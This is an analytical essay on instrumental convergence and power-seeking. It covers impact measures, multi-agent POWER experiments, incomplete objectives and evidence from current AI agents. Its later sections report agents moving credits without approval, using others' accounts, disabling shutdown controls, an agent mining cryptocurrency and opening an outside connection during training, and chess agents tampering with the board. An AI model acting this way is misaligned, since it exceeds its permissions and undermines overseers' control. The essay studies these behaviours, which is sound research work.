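Arguments for instrumental convergence often claim that resources would "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promote" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, as measuring impact does.

If the baseline for promoting a goal is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet an applicant who is certain to get a job unless they send an annoying email should do nothing. If the baseline is instead not performing the action in question, an action can guarantee success without counting as promoting the goal. Suppose an email to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and the applicant will write to one if not the other. Writing to the head of department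 then doesn't count, because the applicant would otherwise have secured the job by writing to the dean.

Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. One action promotes a goal rather than another action if success is more likely with the first than with the second. The claim about resources then splits into two:

- Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal.
- Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes almost any goal.

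Sharadin accepts that an agent has a reason to prefer extreme resources to none, whatever its goals, but doesn't find this worrying because agents rarely have only those two options. Similarly, a man has a reason to eat people rather than poison, whatever his goals, but this should frighten his neighbors only if he has nothing else to eat. People could even make sure that AI agents always have a moderate option, for example by giving them a basic income.

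It would be worrying if extreme resources gave an agent a better chance of achieving its goals than moderate resources do, but Sharadin considers this claim false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

Having $1 million instead of $1 could slightly improve the gum buyer's chance of success, since a single dollar could be lost, but trying to get the million could reduce that chance. Suppose the buyer has a 99% chance of success with $1 and would have a 99.99% chance with $1 million. If trying to get the million carries a 5% risk that the shop will close first, the chance of success falls to about 95%.

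Sharadin also considers an account without probability, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world more like the one the goal describes. If someone wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain counted does this. Extra dollars don't, but neither does buying a notepad to keep track of the count, so the account is poorly suited to a question about means. Its defenders usually combine it with probability, and then they again need to name an alternative.

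Open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible, are the hardest cases for Sharadin, who replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Even for these goals, seeking extreme resources is harder than seeking moderate ones, and failure can be more damaging. How much this difficulty and risk matter depends on the job and on how the agent gets its resources. Painting two hundred cars takes a limited amount of paint, but an agent that has to raise a company's sales can always find a use for another server. If it can rent one with a single request, the difficulty and risk of trying to get the server barely reduce the benefit of having it.

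## How one agent's resources affect what others can do

If a company's sales agent rents one more server, it may outbid a hospital that needed one, or it may use a machine that would otherwise have sat idle. The agent gains the same amount of power either way, but others lose something only if it outbids the hospital. So how closely an agent's resources track its impact depends on how often its gains reduce what others can do.

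### Impact as a change in what can be achieved

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alexander Turner suggests that bad impact might be described as a loss of our ability to achieve our goals. Impact in general is then any change in that ability, up or down. Turner measures the ability by attainable utility, which is how well an agent could do at a goal from now on if it acted as well as possible. This is like the money someone could make within a year, rather than the money they already have.

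On this account, an agent can have an impact in two ways. It can use up resources, so they are no longer available for other goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because almost all the energy is left for other things, while turning the planet into paperclips has an enormous impact because nobody gets the energy back. An agent can also become more able to achieve goals in general. Slightly improving a program for one task changes little else, but discovering a powerful algorithm that helps with almost everything counts as a large impact even before the agent uses it.

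Turner proves that an agent can't improve its prospects for its own goal, compared with doing nothing, without changing its prospects for at least one other goal. But the proof covers every goal a computer could represent, including ones nobody has, so the change may not matter to anyone.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turn the idea into a formula. The designer picks n auxiliary goals, which the agent uses only to measure its impact. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

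PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent then subtracts a scaled version of the penalty from its reward for the task, R:

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

λ sets how heavily impact counts. SCALE(s) can be the sum of the Q-values after doing nothing, so the result does not depend on the units of reward.

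Suppose the painting agent has three auxiliary goals, and after doing nothing it could still get 10 for each.

| Action | Paint houses | Heat a hall | Light the streets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Use up most of the paint | 4 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Take over an idle generator | 10 | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Do both | 4 | 13 | 13 | 12 |

SCALE is 30, so the scaled penalty is 0.2 for using up the paint, 0.2 for taking the generator, and 0.4 for doing both. If gains could offset losses, doing both would have no penalty. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give another reason to penalize gains. An agent that expects people to shut it down could do better at most goals by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

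### The agent's ability and everyone else's

The formula measures the agent's own ability, although the definition it came from is about humanity's. Turner makes this substitution because humanity's ability is complicated to model and because measuring the agent's own ability turned out to produce better behavior.

Experiments offer some support for the related shortcut of using random auxiliary goals in place of the ones people care about. In a small grid world in *Conservative Agency*, the agent had to reach a target without pushing a crate into a corner, where it would stay for good. The auxiliary goals were random numbers attached to states, so none was about crates. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate, but five were enough. In *Avoiding Side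 Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complicated world.

An agent that keeps its ability to achieve a few goals tends to keep its ability to achieve many others. But this is evidence about one agent's abilities, and a second agent's may change quite differently. Turner imagines someone who takes over a settlement you built, fortifies it and hires guards to keep you out. The new owner can farm the land, trade its products or give it back to you, while you can do very little with it.

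The penalty would register this takeover because the new owner gains options, but it could miss a subtler one. Suppose the painting agent shares a workshop with its neighbors, then changes the lock and keeps the only key. The agent's own attainable utilities hardly change, because it could already use the workshop, but its neighbors can no longer get in. The measure is also harder to apply than an electricity meter because, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out, someone has to compute the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal.

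### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. A large asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for almost everyone, whatever their goals. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that when an agent's goal conflicts with ours, the best way for the agent to pursue it tends to be catastrophic for us because the agent benefits from gaining power.

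Such an agent, like the one in the Bit Universe, doesn't have to want to hurt anyone. Turner allows for exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is harmless, even if nobody wanted it to have that goal. An agent that wants to hurt people could cause a catastrophe without any interest in power as a means.

For the conjecture to hold, power must be useful for most goals, and beyond some point one agent's power must reduce everyone else's. Single-agent models can help show only whether power is useful, so researchers needed models with at least two agents to study how one agent's power affects others.

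### A human and an AI in a maze

In *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo put two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, in a maze of 31 cells. They wanted to know whether the positions that give one agent more POWER give the other less.

Harris and Suo assume that the AI learns so much faster than the human that the human's policy seems fixed. For each reward function, the human first learns the best policy while the AI moves at random. They then freeze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best response to it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions.

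A state s consists of the positions of both agents. The definitions of POWER resemble the one for a single agent:

Human's POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

AI's POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

R_H and R_A are the two agents' rewards in state s. V_H is the total discounted reward the human collects with its frozen policy while the AI follows its new one, and V_A is the AI's total under the same two policies. So the human's POWER measures how well its frozen policy works once the AI has learned to respond to it. The human might do better if it could adapt.

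In these experiments, the two agents' goals were unrelated. Every reward was an independent random number between 0 and 1. We might expect such agents to be indifferent to each other's positions, which would put the correlation between their POWERs near 0. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together, and one of −1 that one always falls as the other rises. Harris and Suo found negative correlations in every version of the maze:

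| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The differences in POWER behind these figures can be small. With a short planning horizon and shared cells, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI stood at a junction, where it had more places to go. The AI's POWER depended very little on where the human stood.

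When agents are banned from sharing a cell, each can block the other. Agents with a short horizon then both lose POWER when they stand side by side, so they have a common interest in keeping apart, which weakens the conflict between them. In the example above, with the ban, the human had less POWER when the AI stood next to it in the corridor (0.640) than when the AI stood at the junction (0.651).

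With a long horizon, the same ban on sharing cells makes the conflict worse, because the AI can trap the human in a dead end. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in the dead end and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris and Suo were surprised by how abruptly this effect appeared as they raised γ past about 0.9. When the agents could share cells, however, planning further ahead reduced the conflict.

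Agents with unrelated goals get in each other's way even though they can walk through each other, probably because the rewards depend on both agents' positions. Whenever the AI takes a step, every cell in the maze has a new value for the human, as if someone's enjoyment of the kitchen depended on which room the AI was in. An AI with more options can rearrange these values to suit itself more often, which upsets the human's plans. The setup therefore includes a good deal of interference, and the human can't respond to it because its policy is frozen.

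The problem is smaller when the agents' goals partly agree. On an open grid of nine cells, Harris had earlier found a correlation of about −0.5 between the agents' POWERs when their goals were unrelated. This correlation rose to zero once the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2, and to 1 when their rewards were identical. The 0.2 threshold depends on how the experimenters mix shared and unrelated goals.

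Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, and they report only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. The mazes also contain nothing that an agent can store or use up. The experiments show that agents can come into conflict without opposed goals, but they don't measure how much POWER a person loses when an AI buys another server.

### When rewards add up to a fixed total

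Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, proved a more general result for constant-sum games. These are games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c, so any gain for one player is a loss for the others. Stavrianos defines a player's POWER as the best expected reward it could get given how the others play, averaged over the goals it might have. The theorem is that

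the sum of all players' POWER ≥ c

The two sides are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

For example, two players each show a coin. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ, so c is 1.

| How they play | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
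| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First tosses its coin, second always shows heads | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Both toss their coins | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When both players always show heads, either could be sure of winning, the first by continuing to show heads and the second by switching to tails. If the first player starts tossing its coin instead, the second can no longer exploit its habit. The first player's POWER stays the same because it depends only on how the second plays. As players improve, they make fewer mistakes that others can exploit, and their total POWER shrinks to the fixed sum. Stavrianos thinks this matches the intuition behind Turner's conjecture, that agents don't fight over resources until they are fairly advanced.

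This measure gives two chess beginners a lot of POWER, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly, even though neither knows how to. So total POWER can fall without anyone losing something they could have used.

The condition on the rewards is also very restrictive. A company and its painting agent both do badly if the workshop burns down, so they are not playing a constant-sum game. At the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards, Stavrianos suspects that they can all have their maximum POWER at once. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* hypothesizes that between these extremes, POWER is scarcer when the players' goals agree less.

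Agreement here means wanting the same outcome. Two agents that each want to drink as much coffee as possible have goals that sound identical, but they want different outcomes and compete for the coffee.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Constant-sum games assume that the players' interests are opposed. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that limited resources can create a conflict even when the agent pursues something people want. In the paper's model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but the objective they give the agent includes only J of them, where J is less than L. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. Because resources are limited, beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

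Their first theorem covers an agent that keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state. In that state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum. If one of them were higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends videos. Its designers value the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The model represents users' limited attention by capping the sum of the squares of these four numbers at 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, since well-being is very hard to measure.

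Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below 0. If the system raises revenue and engagement equally, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's score | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

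The designers gain at first, but end up with less than they started with. The squares add up to 100 in every row, so the system uses all the available attention throughout, and a meter that recorded only the total would show no change.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no upper limit. One condition is that if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than whatever level of value we choose. Another is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that leaves something out, and always rewards more of the attributes it mentions, eventually pushes the total value below the chosen level. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose job is complete when two hundred cars are pink, because one more pink car adds nothing to its score.

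Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the second theorem doesn't establish that things will get worse than they are now. In Neth's example, people value the sum of two attributes, x and y, such as happiness and beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and resources limit them so that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

An agent that counts only x ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If both attributes started at 3, the total value has fallen from 6 to 4.25. If both started at 2, it has risen from 4 to 4.25, because y could fall by only 2 while x rose by about 2.25. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, even though an incomplete objective can do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

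Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. The example meets this condition if both attributes start at 3, but not if they start at 2. The condition is plausible for something like clean water. If it holds, the agent eventually leaves people worse off, although the result doesn't show how long that would take.

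Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every omitted attribute exactly as it was, because its gains then leave people no worse off. This supports the idea of a low-impact agent, but the designer would need a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. They also suggest that people could keep updating the objective to cover whatever they care about most at the time. Neth replies that people use incomplete objectives because some things are difficult or impossible to measure, and these updates would require measuring them.

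### Power that others can share

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't rivalrous at all. A group of friends is ordering a pizza, and they all like mushrooms and green peppers. They are also so deferential that if any of them suggested another topping, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and none has it at another's expense.

The example works because everyone is willing to give way. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves the exact conditions for future work.

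Trade can increase the power of agents who don't defer to each other. If the painting company swaps some spare paint for a builder's spare van, each can take on jobs it couldn't do before. Turner's definition would count the swap as an impact because it changes what both can achieve, so a large impact in this sense can be good for everyone involved.

An agent can also use a rivalrous resource to help others, for example by using electricity to schedule a hospital's operations. It can harm them with a non-rivalrous resource, for example by copying their passwords and locking them out of their accounts.

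*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines AI assistants that try to increase their user's empowerment, roughly the user's control over what happens next. Such an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment, because some actions that help the user also hurt the bystander. The danger is clearest when the assistant controls a bottleneck, such as the only door between two rooms. Other actions help both people, or help one without hurting the other, so whether the bystander gains or loses overall depends on how often the assistant chooses harmful actions. Opening the door for both people may take no more energy than keeping one of them out.

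## What has been observed in current AI systems

Researchers can now test two parts of the argument on real AI agents. Most of these are language models that run commands and write files until they finish a job or reach a limit. If resources are as useful as Omohundro thought, a bigger budget should let an agent do more. And if agents pursue what is useful, they should sometimes take resources that nobody told them to take. The evidence that bigger budgets help agents is much stronger than the evidence that agents seek them, and an agent can use its budget well without trying to enlarge it.

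### What a bigger budget adds

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that processes more tokens generally uses more computing power, so testers usually cap the tokens for each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has raised these caps to see how much more agents can do.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute let agents use up to 50 million tokens on each hacking task. Every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI's illustration is a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. As a formula, this is

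success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4% × log₂(tokens / 2 million)

The model gained its first 5.4 points from 2 million extra tokens, but beyond 50 million tokens, the same gain took another 50 million. A run capped at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average.

On some tasks, the gains from using more tokens show no sign of a limit yet. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attacked simulated computer networks, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved their performance by up to 59%. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best recent models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when they used 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours, so twenty times the tokens allowed tasks about seven times as long.

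Bigger budgets also help with ordinary programming. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed by the research group Epoch AI and METR, an organization that tests AI agents, requires an agent to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many other coding benchmarks cap an agent's spending at $1 to $10, which would have ended this run long before it finished.

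### Where the gains level off

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones. For five benchmarks, they averaged the results of six models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
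| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the largest budget, which was less than double the usual one, so the small gain there doesn't show a plateau. HealthBench is a clearer case of a plateau, since 625 times the usual budget made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

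AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. An agent answering a medical question has no such check. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, with a gain of 15.5 points when the agents learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't.

More spending can also just prolong a failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that extra money helped agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks but hardly helped on one where they investigated attacks. In the investigations, it often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the crucial clue. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly used up its token budget on a set of hacking tasks but did almost no better with a much larger one, so its heavy use was not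 a sign of power.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on problems that have no perfect answer, such as packing shapes or speeding up a program. They compared each agent with the simplest way to use more tokens, starting from scratch several times and keeping the best attempt. If someone makes eleven independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the eleventh in 10 out of 11 cases. The agents at first improved faster than they would have by restarting, then more slowly. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may commit to an approach early and use its remaining tokens to refine it. The best human contestants in programming competitions improved faster the longer they worked.

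### The same budget in different hands

An agent's results also depend on how it divides its budget. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three separate sessions and kept the best result. Their ratings imply that this would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short sessions about 89% of the time, though all three approaches use 100 million tokens in total.

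With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. A token budget that kept an agent harmless in 2024 might therefore not keep its successor harmless.

The computing power an agent uses while it works is an incomplete measure of its power, partly because it leaves out the computing power used to train the agent. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much when it runs to reach the same performance.

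Caps can still sharply limit what a particular agent can do on a particular task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent had to build simulations of electrical circuits. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, it succeeded in 1 of 48 runs, because it usually reached the cap before it had written anything. With a cap of 230,000, it succeeded in 32 of 62. The higher cap also cut the energy used per solved task to between an eighth and a fourteenth of what it had been under the lower one, because far fewer runs ended with nothing.

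### Taking credits from another team

Testing whether agents take resources unasked is harder, because the tester has to provide an opportunity without suggesting that the agent take it. An early benchmark, MACHIAVELLI (2023), used text adventure games, in which seizing power may just be part of a good story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that later experiments often measured power-seeking through substitutes, such as refusing to shut down or cheating at chess. In one experiment, agents playing a very strong chess program sometimes altered the board, especially when told that they couldn't win normally. Altering the board doesn't give an agent the money or computing power that Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot would seek.

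In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko built a more direct test from seven ordinary office tasks. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can cut back services or request more money, but it also has a tool that can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job to a cluster of AI processors before a deadline and could use a more privileged account that isn't its own. In other tasks, the agent can disable shutdown controls or keep hidden notes for later sessions.

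Ten models did each job under eight sets of conditions, three times each. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Some conditions made a large difference:

| Change in conditions | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official route blocked instead of open | +15.7 |
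| Shortcut permitted instead of forbidden | +6.2 |
| Rules vague instead of clear | +4.8 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless for the job | −7.6 |

Each set of conditions had 210 runs. The differences in the table imply that the models took the shortcut at most 6 times in the ordinary version and at least 36 times when the official route was blocked. Some of the 86 cases came from runs where the rules allowed the shortcut, so 5.1% is not a rate of rule-breaking.

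Use of the shortcut fell when it became useless, which is the best evidence here for instrumental behavior. Permission was the same in both versions, so a model that merely did whatever it was allowed to do should have used the shortcut equally often.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a budget example in which the model GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after cutting services. It took exactly 500 from another team and openly reported the transfer. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Neither model stockpiled anything. GLM-5.1 behaved like an agent with a small, bounded task, which has no use for more resources than the task requires.

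### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code, used resources without being asked to during training. The company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the traffic kept returning. They compared its timing with their training logs and found that it matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

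One AI agent used some of the processors assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing computing work. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

Here an agent diverted a valuable resource outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. It is less clear that the agent acquired the resource for a purpose. The team calls the incidents "instrumental side effects", but something is instrumental only if it is a means to a goal. The mining didn't help with the assigned tasks, and the team doesn't identify another goal that the money would have served. Gathering money that an agent has no use for is also odd behavior by Omohundro's standards.

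### Prompts, stories and rewards

Language models can take resources, or do other things their users would disapprove of, without reasoning that doing so would be useful. The wording of a prompt may suggest the behavior, or a model may imitate the text it learned from, which includes many stories about rebellious machines. Training may also have rewarded similar actions.

Prompts affect how often models misbehave. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) found that models under pressure often chose tools the testers had marked as high-risk. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues applied much less pressure and saw far less misbehavior. When they repeated the blocked version of three jobs with the Gemini models, the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a policy reminder reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving the model an approved way to report that it was stuck. A model determined to get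 the credits would have had little reason to change its plan because of a reminder.

The way researchers develop a test can also mislead them. Suppose they write a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, then adjust the details until the model misbehaves. Removing the threat will probably reduce the misbehavior even if the threat itself had no effect on the model, because they adjusted the other details with the threat in place. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues described this problem in *Propensity Inference* (2026) and tried to reduce it by adjusting their scenarios on random combinations of conditions. Anthropic similarly urges caution about the rates in its own audits, because its researchers were searching for failures.

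Järviniemi and colleagues ran more than 600,000 trials with 23 models. They randomly varied six conditions that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, such as whether its values conflicted with people's and whether a forbidden action would work. They also varied six others, such as the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently. Each set of conditions accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the models' behavior.

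Whether a forbidden action would work made little difference to the models' behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models responded more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They add that their hints about consequences were often subtle, so the models may have missed them. In *Instrumental Choices*, an agent could discover that the official route was blocked, which may be why the usefulness of the forbidden action mattered more there. Describing the stakes as critical, or even existential, had no comparable effect in that test, although it would have made the story more dramatic.

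In one of the scenarios, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a plan to buy more AI processors, and the model can let the plan go ahead by not sending it. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email unless the scenario included a conflict between the model's values and people's. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it, as a careful assistant might do with a contentious instruction. So models that didn't send the email may not have been protecting their supply of computing power, even though it looks that way.

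Reward in training is a plausible explanation for the shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, which could teach them to try the official route first and then whatever else works. Such an agent would still use resources as a means, but only to complete its current task. This explanation fits ROME less well because mining didn't help complete any task, although training can also reinforce a useless action that happens to occur in a successful run. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* discusses the ROME case as an example of "implicit agency", a tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own, but this description doesn't identify what the mining was for.

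### Convergence, or a single case

An experiment showing that agents with different goals converge on a resource would have to give the same model several unrelated goals and make the same resource available each time. The model would have to take the resource when it helped with the goal, and only then.

*Instrumental Choices* comes closest, because it covers seven jobs and includes a version in which the shortcut is useless. But the shortcuts differ from job to job. Three jobs accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The agent took credits in only one of those three, and none of them was the job with the more privileged computing account. The test is therefore stronger evidence that at least some models tend to get around obstacles than that they tend to collect a particular resource. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark of instrumental goals in language models, is narrower, and Wiedermann-Möller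 and colleagues say it partly tests what models can do, not only what they tend to choose. ROME is a single case, with no known goal behind the mining.

The budget experiments are much better evidence of convergence, but they support only what Thorstad calls Goal Realization, the claim that some things are useful for many goals. Extra computing power helped with hacking, mathematics and programming, but hardly at all with medical questions. The evidence for Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will go after such things, is a low rate of shortcuts concentrated in a few models and jobs.

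Incidents outside controlled experiments don't fill this gap. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that agents in AISI's security tests went beyond their instructions and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safety filters, and some of the prompts contained mistakes. The accounts are resources, but leaving them behind doesn't show that the agents meant later agents to use them.

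## When resource use and impact come apart

Results from current agents vary by task and by model. Similarly, how closely an agent's resource use tracks its impact depends on its goal, how far ahead it looks, the risks it faces, its surroundings, and what the measure of resource use includes.

If an agent has no good reason to gather resources, instrumental convergence wrongly predicts that it will, but measuring its resource use isn't misleading, because an agent that uses little will often do little. The problem is much worse for anyone who relies on such measurements when an agent gains power through something they don't count, because low measured use is then falsely reassuring.

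### Goals that need few resources

Levinstein and Rushing describe someone who wants a sandwich and already has the ingredients at home. They point out that this person can foresee every step and has little need to prepare for surprises. A goal like this is satiable, meaning more resources stop helping beyond some point.

An agent's use for resources also depends on how it values the outcomes it isn't aiming for. Tarsney's easily pleased agent mainly wanted protection from one bad outcome. The painting agent would be similar if it were almost equally satisfied with any color but gave a very low value to a fire in the workshop. It would want sprinklers, but would have little use for a larger budget once it had them.

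Some agents may dislike power itself. Thorstad thinks most people don't seek to rule the world partly because they expect to fail, but also because they find the prospect unappealing. To restrain an agent, such an aversion has to outweigh what the agent would gain from the power. Suppose the painting agent has a 95% chance of success with its own budget and a 99% chance if it takes over the town's. If it subtracts more than 0.04 from its utility for holding that much power, it leaves the town's budget alone. If its chance with its own budget were only 50%, it would have to subtract more than 0.49. An aversion strong enough to restrain an agent that will probably succeed with its own resources may therefore be too weak when the agent's chances are worse.

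An aversion to power also differs from an aversion to using resources, because an agent could refuse to control anyone and still use a huge amount of electricity.

### The Sorcerer's Apprentice

A small goal doesn't guarantee small resource use. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* describes the broom as an agent with this utility function:

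U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The broom gets nothing extra for a second cauldron or for more water than the first can hold. But it can't be certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximizes its expected utility:

expected utility = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(empty) = P(full)

The probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure and has spare resources, it will use them to become a little surer.

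If each further precaution halves the remaining chance of failure, the first adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success and the tenth adds about 0.0001. These gains soon become tiny but never reach zero, and U subtracts nothing for a flooded workshop. In MIRI's version, Mickey's own utility function subtracts 10 points if the workshop floods and a million if someone dies.

MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same utility function to explain why Mickey soon faces an army of brooms. Extra brooms make it more likely that the cauldron will be full even if something happens to the first one, so a broom has a reason to make them without any urge to survive or reproduce.

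Limiting the goal in time or place restricts resource use less than it seems to. If the cauldron only has to be full at noon, the broom has no use for water after noon, but it can use any amount before then. The cauldron stands in one room, but the water can come from a river outside.

The broom is dangerous because it maximizes its chance of success. An agent that stopped once its chance of success reached 99.9% would leave the spare resources alone, provided it didn't build a maximizer to help it. MIRI warns that a system with a modest overall goal may contain parts that maximize something else, such as how efficiently the system uses memory. Its resource use would then depend on those parts as well as on the goal its designers gave it.

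The argument also assumes that extra resources are available and that using them has no drawback for the agent. Current agents don't always take extra resources to make success more certain, even when they can. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took exactly 500 from the other team, although a few more would have protected it against a mistake in its calculations.

### Deadlines and impatience

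Gathering resources takes time that an agent could spend on its goal. Suppose it can collect a reward of 1 at every step from now on. Or it can spend k steps gathering resources, without any reward, and then collect m at every step. With a discount rate of γ, the two plans are worth

start now: 1 / (1 − γ)

gather first: m × γᵏ / (1 − γ)

Gathering first is better only if

m × γᵏ > 1

If ten steps of gathering would double the agent's reward, it should gather only if γ is above about 0.93. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

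| Steps spent gathering | Lowest γ if reward doubles | Lowest γ if reward rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.977 |

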